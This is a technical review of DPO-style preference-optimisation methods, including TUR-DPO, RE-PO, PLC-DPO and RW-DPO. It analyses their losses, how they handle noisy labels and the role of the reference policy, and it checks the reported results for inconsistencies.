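
The functions f_sem and f_topo are linear calibrators. Their slopes cannot be negative, so a better score never lowers the reward. Let Δr be the chosen response's shaped reward minus the rejected one's. The TUR-DPO loss for one pair is

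loss = −w·log σ(β(Δθ − Δref) + γΔr)

The default settings are β = 2, γ = 1, a = 0.6 and λ = 0.5. One training step has this order:

1. Draw the graphs for the chosen and rejected responses.
2. Compute the scores, the uncertainties and the weight.
3. Optionally, update the calibrators with a weighted Bradley–Terry step, so that the shaped reward predicts the labels better.
4. Update the policy on the loss above.
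5. Optionally, update the reference as an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy.

Abas and colleagues call the method free of rollouts because no step samples new responses. The first step still generates text, since a language model has to write several graphs for every response. On a fixed dataset, a program can cache the graphs and reuse them in later epochs.

Suppose that in the worked pair, the chosen response's calibrated semantic score is 1.5 higher than the rejected one's, and its topology score is 0.75 higher. Suppose also that the chosen response has an uncertainty of 1.2 and the rejected one 0.8. Then Δr = 0.9 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 1, and the average uncertainty of 1 gives a weight of 0.6. With β = 1, the value inside σ rises from 2 to 3. The gradient factor is 0.6 × 0.047 = 0.028, less than a quarter of DPO's 0.119.

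### What the policy learns from an added reward

Abas and colleagues relate their loss to a KL-penalised objective that rewards the policy for a high γr. They write that minimising the loss moves the policy towards this objective's optimum, which they give as proportional to πref·exp(βγr). At that optimum, the relative margin equals βγΔr.

The loss has a different minimum. With a fixed shaped reward and enough labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model with a true reward r*, the value inside σ settles at the true gap Δr*, as for any added offset. Therefore

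β × relative margin = Δr* − γΔr

The policy learns only the part of the preference that the shaped reward leaves unexplained. The weight does not change this, because it is the same whichever response won. With β = 1, the two optima agree only when the true gap happens to be exactly twice γΔr, as these values for a true gap of 2 show:

| Shaped reward gap, γΔr | Relative margin at the loss's minimum | Relative margin at the stated optimum |
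|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | 3 |

If the reward overstates the gap, the policy learns to favour the rejected response relative to the reference. Fitting the calibrators to the same labels makes the problem worse, because the better they predict the labels, the less remains for the policy to learn. Two linear calibrators will not explain every preference, but they were built to capture sound reasoning, so what remains is likely to include tone and style.

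A smaller inconsistency concerns the meaning of β. The stated objective multiplies the KL divergence by 1/β, but the loss multiplies the relative margin by β, which implies a KL coefficient of β. At the default setting, the two coefficients are 0.5 and 2. The table uses β = 1, where they are equal, so the conflict does not affect it.

*Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019) uses the added term for the opposite purpose. It concerns classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, which often learn shortcuts such as telltale words in the second sentence. The method first trains a deliberately limited classifier on the shortcut alone, then trains the main classifier to fit what the first leaves unexplained, so that the main classifier does not learn the shortcut. In TUR-DPO, the quality of the reasoning takes the place of the shortcut.

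*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* tests the same formula with language models, adding a multiple of the difference in length to the loss where TUR-DPO adds γΔr. Ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long, on average, as those in the preference data. With the added term, the answers stayed much closer in length to the SFT model's, so the policy learned less of the property that the term measured.

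A loss that trains a policy towards both the labels and a second reward has to subtract the gap in that second reward. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, derive this for several objectives at once, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. They start from the policy that is optimal for the combined reward, then solve for the part that produced the labels, which gives the other rewards a minus sign. Amini and colleagues also subtract their offset. Subtracting γΔr in TUR-DPO would train the policy towards both sound reasoning and the labels. One could instead use the squared distillation loss to reach the stated optimum, which depends on the shaped reward alone.

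### Larger or smaller updates for clear wins?

The formula for the minimum applies to training with many labels per pair and enough steps to converge. Real runs have one label per pair and stop early, so the offset mainly affects the size of each update. At the start of training, an added offset of 2 lowers the factor that scales a pair's update from DPO's 0.5 to 0.119, and an offset of −2 raises it to 0.881. Training therefore gives more weight to pairs in which the chosen response has the worse-scoring reasoning.

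Abas and colleagues write that γΔr expands the margin when reasoning is sound and contracts it when support is weak. This is true of the number inside σ, but a larger number there means a smaller update. DPO-F+, a loss for training models to explain code repairs, also adds a scaled reward gap. In *Beyond Correct Patches*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) similarly write that clear wins trigger larger updates than near-ties, but the loss's gradient gives a clear win with an offset of 2 about a quarter of the initial update of a near-tie with an offset of 0.1.

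DPO-F+ nevertheless did well in their tests. On beginners' programming exercises, the share of repairs that passed the tests at the first attempt rose from 10.9% with DPO to 14.2% with DPO-F+. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, the number resolved rose from 15 to 20. In a study with 200 developers, participants picked its explanations in 54.3% of three-way comparisons, against 23.1% for DPO's. These gains do not show that the policy learned from the reward in the way Fang and colleagues describe, because putting more weight on pairs that are difficult to rank by reward might help for a different reason.

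### Uncertainty with the opposite sign

The shaped reward contains −λu, which looks like the pessimism that Houliston and colleagues built into DPO. Inside the TUR-DPO loss this term becomes −γλΔu, where Δu is the chosen response's uncertainty minus the rejected one's, whereas the pessimistic penalty enters with a plus sign. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) separately derives the same plus sign.

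The sign decides which response the uncertainty favours. With the pessimistic sign, β × relative margin equals Δr* − Δu at the optimum. With the TUR-DPO sign, and setting the semantic and topology terms aside, the optimum is instead

β × relative margin = Δr* + γλΔu

The policy gives the more uncertain response extra probability. In the worked pair, Δu is 0.4 and γλ is 0.5, so the uncertainty term raises the optimum from 2 to 2.2. A pessimistic penalty of the same strength would lower it from 2 to 1.8.

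Both problems arise because the loss adds the reward gap, which reverses the effect of every term in the gap. This makes the policy favour uncertain responses, although the shaped reward itself is pessimistic and falls with uncertainty. Subtracting the gap would make the policy favour sound reasoning and avoid uncertain responses. The weight w discounts uncertain pairs under either sign.

### Results on six tasks

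The experiments used two families of open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, three random seeds per setting and 614,000 preference pairs. People labelled the pairs for Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues. For mathematics, reasoning puzzles and factual questions, which supplied 58% of the pairs, a model wrote four answers to each prompt and a language-model judge ranked them. The top answer became the chosen response, and a lower-ranked answer with a similar probability under the reference policy became the rejected one.

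It is unclear from the description of the data how GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, supplies 64,000 pairs when it has only about 7,500 training problems and the procedure makes one pair per prompt.

In the table, the first two columns of scores come from the full test sets. The last three come from a human evaluation with 200 examples per task and two raters.

| Task | DPO | TUR-DPO | DPO, human evaluation | PPO, human evaluation | TUR-DPO, human evaluation |
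|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 58.7 | 62.8 | 59.2 | 62.0 | 63.1 |
| MATH, harder problems | 33.4 | 36.0 | 34.1 | 35.5 | 36.4 |
| BBH, reasoning puzzles | 43.9 | 46.7 | 44.5 | 46.0 | 47.2 |
| Factual questions | 41.8 | 45.1 | 45.0 | 45.4 | 45.7 |
| Reddit summaries | 61.2 | 64.8 | 60.5 | 63.7 | 64.1 |
| Dialogue | 65.5 | 67.9 | 64.7 | 67.9 | 67.2 |

TUR-DPO solves 54 more of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems than DPO, and Abas and colleagues report a p-value of 0.011. The comparison with PPO is much less certain. TUR-DPO is ahead on five tasks and behind on dialogue, but no gap exceeds 1.2 points, which is fewer than three examples in 200. With 200 examples, a single score near 63% has a standard error of about 3.4 points. The data are consistent with TUR-DPO matching PPO, but they are too few to show that it exceeds PPO on reasoning.

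The structure of the answers also improved. On GSM8K, average path coverage rose from 61.5% with DPO to 69.3%, and circular arguments became rarer. With a reward that measures structure, minimising the loss should have made structure worse. Either the runs stopped far from the minimum and some other effect of the offset helped, or the code differs from the printed formula. Running the same code with the sign reversed would test this directly.

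Longer answers gained the most. On GSM8K, the gain was 1.2% for the shortest quarter of answers and 7.8% for the longest, in a table that labels these figures as relative gains. On factual questions, however, the overall relative gain is 7.9% and the largest gain for any quarter is 6.4%, although an overall gain cannot exceed the largest quarter's gain. The table's figures are close to the overall results if they are read as percentage points.

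### Which component produces the gain?

An ablation removes one component at a time. Calibration error measures how much a model's stated confidence differs from its accuracy, so lower is better.

| Variant | GSM8K | Factual questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.7 | 41.8 | 0.101 |
| Weight only (γ = 0) | 58.9 | 42.1 | 0.091 |
| Shaped reward only | 60.3 | 43.4 | 0.105 |
| Weight and reward, no topology score | 59.6 | 42.8 | 0.093 |
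| Weight and reward, graph size as the topology score | 57.7 | 41.2 | 0.098 |
| Full TUR-DPO | 62.8 | 45.1 | 0.087 |

The uncertainty weight alone adds 0.2 points on GSM8K, or fewer than three problems. Its clearest effect is on calibration. The shaped reward alone adds 1.6 points but makes calibration slightly worse. Together they add 4.1 points, so 2.3 points of the gain appear only when both are present.

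Abas and colleagues interpret this as synergy between the components. It could also be noise, because the interaction is calculated from four scores. If each score came from an independent single run, the interaction's standard error would be about 2.7 points. Using three seeds and a shared set of test problems reduces that error, but Abas and colleagues don't report the spread between seeds. The pattern does recur on factual questions, where 1.4 of the 3.3 points appear only when the components are combined. Any synergy may come from the calibrator update, which uses the same weights, so uncertain pairs also have less influence on the reward.

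A separate test varied the number of graphs per response. With one graph, there is no variation between graphs to measure, so the weight and the reward use only the aleatoric part of the uncertainty. The GSM8K score was 61.7 with one graph and 62.8 with three, so the extra graphs account for at most about one point. The quality of the graphs mattered more. Simpler prompting or weaker parsing reduced the score to 59.8, and a more careful extractor raised it to 64.1.

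### Why does it withstand flipped labels?

Abas and colleagues also swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the training pairs and measured the effect on GSM8K.

| Labels flipped | DPO | TUR-DPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7 | 62.8 | 4.1 |
| 10% | 56.2 | 60.9 | 4.7 |
| 20% | 47.6 | 55.9 | 8.3 |
| 30% | 42.1 | 51.3 | 9.2 |

With 20% of the labels flipped, TUR-DPO keeps 89% of its original score and DPO keeps 81%. DPO's score is then below the SFT model's score of 52.3. Abas and colleagues attribute the robustness to the uncertainty weight, but the weight does not distinguish flipped labels from correct ones, because it depends on the average uncertainty of the two responses, which stays the same when they are swapped. Since the flips are random, the flipped pairs have the same weights, on average, as the others.

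Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, calculate the weights needed to correct such errors. The logarithm of the ratio between the weights for the two possible labels must equal the shift that the noise causes. For a true reward gap of 2 and 20% flipped labels, a label for the better response would need 2.75 times the weight of a label for the worse one, whereas TUR-DPO always gives both labels the same weight.

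The robustness cannot come from smaller updates overall either. The models were trained with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, so multiplying every pair's loss by 0.7 would have almost no effect on the updates.

The added reward should make flipped labels more harmful. With a true gap of 2 and 20% of labels flipped, the gap that the labels imply falls to 0.99, and DPO's optimum falls from 2 to the same value. If the shaped reward contributes a fixed gap of 1, TUR-DPO's optimum falls from 1 to roughly zero, so the policy learns almost nothing about this pair from the labels. If the reward were subtracted instead, the optimum would fall only from 3 to 1.99, because the flips do not affect the reward. The measured robustness fits a subtracted reward better than the published loss, but this is indirect evidence. The test also did not separate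 the effect of the weight from that of the reward.

### Answers in the wrong format

TUR-DPO's shaped reward doesn't measure presentation, and its answers more often lacked a proper final answer or broke the required format. In samples of 100 errors, such problems made up 13 of the SFT model's errors, 23 of DPO's, 32 of PPO's and 41 of TUR-DPO's. TUR-DPO's share is higher partly because it made fewer errors of other kinds. But if these shares hold on GSM8K, formatting problems spoiled about 15% of all TUR-DPO's answers there, compared with 9% or 10% of DPO's.

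A simple program can catch some of these failures by extracting the last number in an answer or sampling another answer. It raised TUR-DPO's GSM8K score from 62.8 to 65.3 and DPO's from 58.7 to 59.2. Abas and colleagues write that this fully removes the formatting deficit, but the gain of 2.5 points is only about a sixth of 15. They also report that TUR-DPO with this processing beats unprocessed DPO by 2.1 points, but their scores give a difference of 6.6.

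### Compute and carbon figures

The cost estimates are for training to a 65% win rate on dialogue with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs. Abas and colleagues assume that each GPU draws 400 watts, that the data centre uses 30% extra energy, and that each kilowatt-hour emits 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide. These assumptions give 0.208 kg of carbon dioxide per GPU-hour.

| Method | GPU-hours | Reported emissions | Emissions by their own formula |
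|---|---|---|---|
| TUR-DPO | 42 | 8.7 kg | 8.7 kg |
| DPO | 48 | 20.0 kg | 10.0 kg |
| PPO | 67 | 28.0 kg | 13.9 kg |

The reported emissions for DPO and PPO are about twice what the formula gives, while the figure for TUR-DPO is correct. The saving over DPO is therefore 12.5%, not the 56% that the reported figures imply.

They also describe TUR-DPO as having about 15% overhead relative to DPO, although it uses fewer GPU-hours. TUR-DPO reached the target with 3.1 billion tokens of preference data, compared with 3.6 billion for DPO, but this would explain only part of the difference. At 15% more time per token, TUR-DPO would need 47.5 GPU-hours instead of the reported 42.

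The training hours look too low for all of the methods. Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so DPO's 3.6 billion tokens require about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations for a 7-billion-parameter policy. Even at its theoretical peak, an A100 performs only about a third of that in 48 hours. The numbers become plausible if all eight processors ran for 48 hours, but then the energy use and emissions of every method would be eight times higher.

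## Can the model in training detect wrong labels itself?

TUR-DPO's weight cannot distinguish a flipped label from a correct one. To do that, a method needs its own estimate of which response is better. The DPO loss already contains such an estimate in z, which is β times the relative margin. When z is negative, training has moved the policy towards the response labelled as rejected, so either the policy or the label is probably wrong. If most labels are right, the policy may learn the common pattern before it memorises the exceptions, and during that time its margins could help identify wrong labels.

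The simplest method of this kind gives each annotator a reliability η, the probability that one of their labels is right. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, calculate the probability that a particular label is right as

w = ησ(z) / (ησ(z) + (1 − η)σ(−z))

RE-PO then trains the policy on the two-sided soft-label loss, with w as the soft label, and moves η towards the average w. With η = 0.9, w is 0.985 for the worked pair and 0.549 if its label is swapped. The gradient factors are 0.104 and 0.430 respectively, which match those of the loss that maximises the recorded label's probability at a flip rate of 10%. With a single annotator, RE-PO is that loss with the flip rate estimated during training.

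On AlpacaEval 2, a Mistral-7B policy trained with RE-PO had a length-controlled win rate of 35.5%, compared with 28.5% for DPO. That result used a starting η of 0.9. Starting at 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55 gave about 31%.

### Clean, flipped or tied

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, August 2026) adds a third category, "tied", to clean and flipped labels. A label is tied when its pair gives no useful direction. The method standardises each margin and converts it into three routing weights, which mix three losses.

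The standardised margin is

s = (z − μ)/√v

where μ and v are running averages of the mean and variance of z over recent batches. A small floor keeps the denominator away from zero. Each state gets a score:

- clean: log π_clean + s/τ_dir
- flipped: log π_flip − s/τ_dir
- tied: log π_tie − |s|/τ_tie

The three π values are fixed starting preferences, and the two τ values set how quickly the evidence takes over from them. Exponentiating the scores and dividing by their sum gives the routing weights q_clean, q_flip and q_tie. The routed loss is

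q_clean·(−log σ(z)) + q_flip·(−log σ(−z)) + q_tie·log(1 + e^|z|)

The first term is DPO, the second is DPO with the label reversed, and the third pulls the margin towards zero from either side.

In the main experiments, τ_dir is 0.55 and τ_tie is 1.15. With equal starting preferences, a pair at s = −1 has routing weights of 0.02 for clean, 0.91 for flipped and 0.06 for tied. At s = 0, all three weights are one third.

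Because PLC-DPO subtracts the mean, it can treat a label as probably flipped even when the implicit reward favours that label. Suppose the average z is 3 with a standard deviation of 1. The worked pair, at z = 2, then has s = −1, so PLC-DPO treats its label as probably flipped, although the implicit reward gives that label a probability of 88%. If the margins are roughly symmetric, about half of all pairs lie below the mean at any flip rate. In one of Cho and colleagues' diagnostics, "flipped" was the most likely state for 26% of pairs, although they had flipped only 5%. Some of the difference may have come from labelling errors already in the data.

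PLC-DPO treats the routing weights as constants when it computes the gradient (a stop-gradient). Otherwise the policy could lower its loss by changing a pair's routing instead of learning from the pair. The weights still change between updates because they depend on the latest margins.

Early margins carry little information, so the first 7% of training uses ordinary DPO. After that, the final loss is

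(1 − γC)·(DPO loss) + γC·(routed loss)

where γ rises on a schedule to 0.85 and C measures how far the largest routing weight exceeds one third. A pair with equal routing weights therefore trains as in DPO. For the worked pair at s = −1, γC reaches 0.76, and the combined loss pushes z down by 0.62, whereas DPO would push it up by 0.12.

PLC-DPO needs no extra model or forward pass. In an ablation with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the full method beat DPO in 59.0% of comparisons. This fell to 57.6% without the tied state, 51.6% without the flipped state, and 48.9% without the warm-up and the gate. Cho and colleagues averaged these figures over four of the seven test sets, chosen because they showed the clearest trend. The full method lost to DPO on two of the other three.

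### A reliability for every pair

RW-DPO, which Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced in October 2026, estimates a separate reliability w between 0 and 1 for each pair. The probability of the recorded label is

P(label) = w·σ(z) + (1 − w)·σ(−z) = 1/2 + (w − 1/2)·tanh(z/2)

When the reliability w is 1, this is DPO. At w = 1/2, the probability is one half whatever the policy does, so the pair has no influence. At w = 0, the label is treated as reversed, whereas an ordinary loss weight of zero would drop the pair.

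With a free reliability for every pair, the model could explain away any label that contradicts the policy. RW-DPO therefore adds a penalty on u = −log w to the negative log-likelihood:

penalty = λu − u²/(2a) while u is at most aλ, and aλ²/2 beyond that

The penalty is zero at w = 1 and rises steeply as w starts to fall, so small contradictions leave w at exactly 1. It then levels off, becoming constant at w = e^(−aλ), the saturation weight, so a complete reversal incurs a finite penalty.

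To update the reliabilities, Luo and colleagues replace the penalty with its tangent at the current w. The slope of the tangent is k = λ + (log w)/a, or zero if that is negative. With m = tanh(s/2), the new reliability is

- 1, if m is zero or positive
- the smaller of 1 and k(1 − m)/(2|m|(1 + k)), if m is negative and k is positive
- 0, if m is negative and k is zero

Here s is z divided by a robust estimate of z's spread, which is 1.4826 times the median distance from the median. RW-DPO does not subtract the mean, so a pair's reliability falls only when z is negative. The pair in the worked example keeps w = 1 however large the other margins are.

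The full algorithm alternates between policy and reliabilities:

1. Train the policy with ordinary DPO and set every w to 1.
2. Calculate each pair's z, the spread and s.
3. Update the reliabilities.
4. Train the policy on −log P(label), using the unstandardised z.
5. Return to step 2.

The first step matters because reversing every preference of the policy and replacing every w with 1 − w leaves the probability of every label unchanged. The two solutions therefore have the same likelihood, and starting from DPO selects the one in which most labels are right.

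Two settings, the cut and the saturation weight, control the penalty. The cut is how many spreads below zero s must fall before w drops below 1. The language-model experiments used a cut of 0.85 and a saturation weight of 0.005. If the worked pair's label is swapped and the spread is 1, then s = −2 and w settles at 0.64, which lowers the gradient factor from DPO's 0.881 to 0.073. When z is close to zero, the same w leaves about a quarter of DPO's gradient factor. At these settings w never falls below 0.54, so RW-DPO can remove almost all of a label's effect but cannot reverse it.

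### How much can one annotation reveal?

Suppose an observer knows the true reward gap d for a pair and sees one label, which has an equal chance of being faithful or flipped. The best rule is to call the label flipped when it contradicts d. Honest annotators also sometimes prefer the worse response, so the rule fails with probability

1/(1 + e^|d|)

Luo and colleagues prove that no method using one annotation per pair can do better. The last column gives the formula's result for 19,852 pairs, the size of the training set in their noise test.

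| True reward gap | Chance of misjudging a label | Expected mistakes in 19,852 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 9,926 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 5,339 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 2,366 |
| 5 | 0.67% | 133 |
| 9.9 | 0.005% | 1 |

When the gap |d| is large, the chance of a mistake is about e^(−|d|), so n pairs produce about n·e^(−|d|) mistakes. To keep that number below one, the gap must be larger than log n, which is 9.9 here. At a gap of 9.9, about one person in 20,000 would prefer the worse response. The agreement rate among InstructGPT's labellers corresponds to a gap of about 1.6.

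Flipped labels are usually a minority, so a contradiction is weaker evidence of a flip. With a 10% flip rate and a true gap of 2, a label that contradicts the true preference has a 45% chance of being flipped and a 55% chance of being an honest minority opinion. Even an observer who knows the gap should leave that label alone. At this flip rate, a flip becomes the more likely explanation only when the gap exceeds 2.2.

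Detection works much better when the wrong labels are on easy pairs. In simulations where only pairs with a gap of at least 3.5 had flipped labels, RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flips and 0.8% of the correct labels, while PLC-DPO flagged 99% of the flips and 15% of the correct labels. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) reports near-perfect detection on a dialogue dataset whose preferred responses GPT-4 had written. Its method, Hölder-DPO, uses a loss in which strongly contradicted pairs lose their influence, then ranks pairs by σ(z). A policy could do well on that dataset by recognising GPT-4's style, which is much easier than judging two answers of similar quality.

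### What do RW-DPO's guarantees leave out?

Luo and colleagues prove that RW-DPO can learn the right preferences and identify the flips above the detection limit, even if the share of flipped labels stays fixed as the dataset grows. They assume that z is a linear function of a fixed set of features, that reward gaps grow faster than log n, and that every label is either faithful or fully reversed. They also assume that the starting fit is good and that each round solves for the policy exactly, using all the data.

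The language-model runs satisfy few of these conditions. They train a neural network in small batches and use ordinary DPO for the first 7% of updates instead of the full starting fit. The main theorems also require λ to be no larger than the square of the saturation weight, but in these runs λ is 1.34 and the square is 0.000025. A further result drops that requirement but applies only if the penalty permits complete reversal. With a cut of 0.85, that requires a saturation weight above 0.173, and the runs use 0.005. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that neither result covers the language-model settings, where they expect, at best, a bias about as large as the flip rate.

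The case for RW-DPO on language models therefore rests on experiments.

### The noise test

Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B for two epochs on pairs from UltraFeedback, an AI-labelled dataset, after randomly flipping up to 30% of the labels. They then used a Skywork reward model to compare each policy's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of DPO policies trained on the original labels. A win rate of 50% means a policy did as well as DPO without added noise. They gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate. The last column shows how often each policy's implicit reward matched unflipped labels on held-out pairs.

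| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | Mean, 10–30% | Held-out accuracy at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 | 40.7 | 65.3 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 | 36.8 | 66.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 | 45.3 | 64.3 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 | 54.0 | 61.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 | 54.1 | 61.2 |

In the second epoch, neither PLC-DPO nor RW-DPO performed worse as the noise increased, and the difference between them was negligible. After one epoch, however, RW-DPO's win rate fell from 46.2% with 10% of labels flipped to 31.6% with 30% flipped, and PLC-DPO's fell from 44.8% to 32.6%.

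The experimenters knew which labels they had flipped, so they could check which pairs received the corrections. A pair's correction is 1 − w in RW-DPO and the weight that the loss puts on the reversed label in PLC-DPO.

| Labels flipped | PLC-DPO correction on flipped pairs | RW-DPO correction on flipped pairs | Flips that RW-DPO flagged | RW-DPO flags that were flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 26% | 31% | 24% |
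| 20% | 20% | 43% | 31% | 40% |
| 30% | 30% | 51% | 30% | 50% |

PLC-DPO applied its correction to flipped pairs exactly as often as chance would predict. RW-DPO did 1.7 to 2.6 times better than chance, but it missed about 70% of the flipped pairs, and at least half of the pairs it flagged were not flipped. The comparison somewhat disadvantages PLC-DPO because Luo and colleagues recalculated its routing from the final policy, which had already trained on every flipped label twice, whereas RW-DPO's reliabilities are those it used during the second epoch.

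Such low precision is expected from a judge as weak as the policy. If a judge is right 65% of the time and 10% of labels are flipped, only 17% of the labels it contradicts are flips. If 30% of labels are flipped, the share is 44%. RW-DPO does a little better because it flags only the stronger contradictions.

### Gains on unflipped data

Both methods also beat DPO when trained on the original labels, PLC-DPO by 3.8 points and RW-DPO by 2.8. UltraFeedback may contain enough natural errors to explain this. On 8,000 held-out pairs, the Skywork reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the original labels, and Cho and colleagues found that PLC-DPO's flip weight predicted those disagreements fairly well.

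That reward model was also the judge in the noise test and in most of Cho and colleagues' experiments. If PLC-DPO reverses labels that disagree with the judge's scores, its policy will score well whether or not those labels were wrong. Some of the gain remains with a different judge. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, PLC-DPO beat DPO 56.8% of the time on 200 AlpacaEval 2 prompts when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge, compared with 61.4% on the full set of 805 when the Skywork model was.

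Natural errors cannot fully explain PLC-DPO's advantage, because it beat DPO 74.3% of the time even on the dataset with GPT-4's responses, where wrong labels should be rare. Filtering out flipped labels probably doesn't fully explain RW-DPO's results either. If RW-DPO had deleted every pair it flagged at a 30% flip rate, 26% of the remaining labels would still have been flipped. DPO's win rates at flip rates of 20% and 30% were 41.7% and 34.5%, far below RW-DPO's 55.1%. The flagged flips have larger gradients than the others, so removing them should help more than the small drop in flip rate suggests, but probably not enough to account for this gap.

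Held-out accuracy fits label correction even less well. Both methods predict unflipped labels less accurately than DPO does, whereas a method that recovered the true labels should predict them more accurately. When 30% of labels were flipped, DPO's own accuracy fell only from 66.7% to 65.3%, while its win rate dropped by more than 15 points.

The size of the margins is a more likely explanation. Random flips make a preference look weaker without changing which response is favoured. In Luo and colleagues' simulations with random flips, nearly all of RW-DPO's improvement over DPO was in scale. RW-DPO reduced the overall estimation error from 0.632 to 0.381. Direction determines every ranking, and the error in direction fell only from 0.383 to 0.378.

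Larger margins move a language model further from the reference policy, as does more training. On unflipped labels, DPO's win rate rose from 37.8% after one epoch to 50% after two, while PLC-DPO and RW-DPO reached 48.5% and 48.8% after one epoch. The ranking of the older methods also fits this pattern, since cDPO, which limits the margin, did worst, and rDPO, which keeps increasing it, did better than DPO.

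So both methods may work largely by speeding up training or weakening the KL penalty. Luo and colleagues trained every method for the same number of epochs, which does not separate this effect from label correction. Comparing the methods with DPO policies at the same KL divergence from the reference would separate the two.

### Self-confirmation

A policy that corrects its own labels can reinforce its own mistakes. *Enhancing Self-Training Methods* (Radhakrishnan, Davis et al., 2023) describes this problem, known as confirmation bias, in image classifiers trained on model-generated labels. The classifier repeatedly overfits the wrong labels, and after a few rounds the labels stop improving.

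In preference optimisation, the loop might begin with a run of early pairs in which the longer answer happened to win. The policy's margins start to favour length, and a later label that correctly prefers a short answer contradicts them. PLC-DPO can reverse that label, which pushes the margin further towards length and makes the next label that contradicts the margins look even more like a flipped one. RW-DPO is less vulnerable to this loop at its language-model settings because w stays above one half, so a contradicted label still moves the margin in the direction the label indicates, though weakly.

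The frozen reference policy gives some protection. Because z measures the change from the reference, it is zero for every pair at the start, and a preference that the model already had does not count as evidence against a label. The reference in the worked pair favours the rejected response by 20 to 1, but z is positive once the policy has moved towards the chosen one. The loop can directly reinforce only what the policy has learned since training began. The policy's earlier biases matter only through how it generalises from one pair to another.

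Cho and colleagues list the stopped gradient, the running calibration, the warm-up and the gate as further safeguards. The stopped gradient prevents the policy from changing a pair's routing and its loss in the same update, but it does not break the loop described above, which runs across updates. The warm-up and the gate postpone correction until the margins are more informative. Only 1.9% of the total correction took place in the first fifth of training.

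They also tested whether early mistakes persist. With 20% of labels flipped, they extended the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training. If early corrections had done lasting damage, starting them later should have improved detection, measured by AUROC (the probability that a flipped pair gets a higher flip weight than an unflipped one). The AUROC hardly changed, at 0.734 compared with 0.731, while the average win rate rose from 71.0% to 73.6%. This is the best evidence against the objection, although it concerns only one kind of noise.

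An AUROC of 0.73 is well above chance, which is 0.5, and so conflicts with the even spread of corrections that Luo and colleagues measured. Differences in the models and in when the routing was measured may account for it. The result also did not hold when Cho and colleagues flipped labels on hard pairs:

| Hard-pair labels flipped | Mean flip weight, flipped pairs | Mean flip weight, other pairs | AUROC |
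|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.074 | 0.275 | 0.293 |
| 10% | 0.179 | 0.354 | 0.368 |
| 20% | 0.401 | 0.421 | 0.493 |
| 30% | 0.554 | 0.434 | 0.592 |

At flip rates up to 20%, the flipped pairs looked more trustworthy than the rest. This may be because the policy tends to contradict the original labels of hard pairs. Flipping such a label makes it match the policy's prediction, so no disagreement remains to signal that the label is wrong.

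Systematic errors pose a similar problem. Suppose annotators always prefer the answer that sounds more confident. That answer is usually better, so they mislabel only the pairs in which the worse answer sounds more confident. Because every label follows the same rule, DPO learns the rule, no label contradicts the policy, and RW-DPO leaves every label's reliability at 1. Luo and colleagues note that even a minority of such flips can skew the initial fit, and that RW-DPO then stays near that fit. In simulations where 40% of labels were flipped in a way that depended on an irrelevant feature, RW-DPO's error in direction was 1.022 radians, no better than DPO's 1.016.

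Work on self-training suggests using a second model. *CLS* (2022) trains two networks that label examples for each other, so each can correct errors the other has learned. It also warns that checking a model against a moving average of itself can make misclassifications irreversible. For preferences, the second model could be an explicit reward model. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found that DPO's implicit reward consistently did worse than an explicitly trained one, and *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) examines why. But a separate reward model trained on the same biased labels would still learn the same rule.

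An attacker who chooses which labels to flip is harder to defend against than random noise. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) scores each pair by the distance between the two responses' features, rather than using the policy to detect wrong labels. This distance determines how much damage a flip could do and is the same whichever response won. Removing the highest-scoring pairs limits the attack without any risk of self-confirmation, but it discards correct labels along with flipped ones and removes the pairs that influence training most.

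## What does the reference policy do to each pair?

In ordinary DPO, the reference policy affects each pair only through the reference margin Δref. This margin determines where the policy margin should end up, so the reference limits how far the policy drifts. It also determines how much weight the pair gets during training. *Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) emphasises this second role and calls the reference a "data weight adjuster".

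The worked pair shows both roles. The table keeps the policy margin at −1 and β at 1, and varies only the reference margin.

| Reference margin | Gradient factor | Optimal policy margin for a true reward gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.119 | −1 |
| −1 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.731 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.982 | 5 |

A pair has more influence on training when the reference already favours the chosen response. Changing Δref always changes both the pair's target and the strength of its gradient, whereas an uncertainty weight changes only the strength of the gradient.

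### Premature satisfaction

The worked pair comes from *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), where it illustrates a problem the paper calls premature satisfaction. The gradient factor has already fallen to 0.119, although the policy still prefers the rejected response. If training brings the two responses to even odds, the factor will have fallen to 0.047, compared with 0.5 without a reference.

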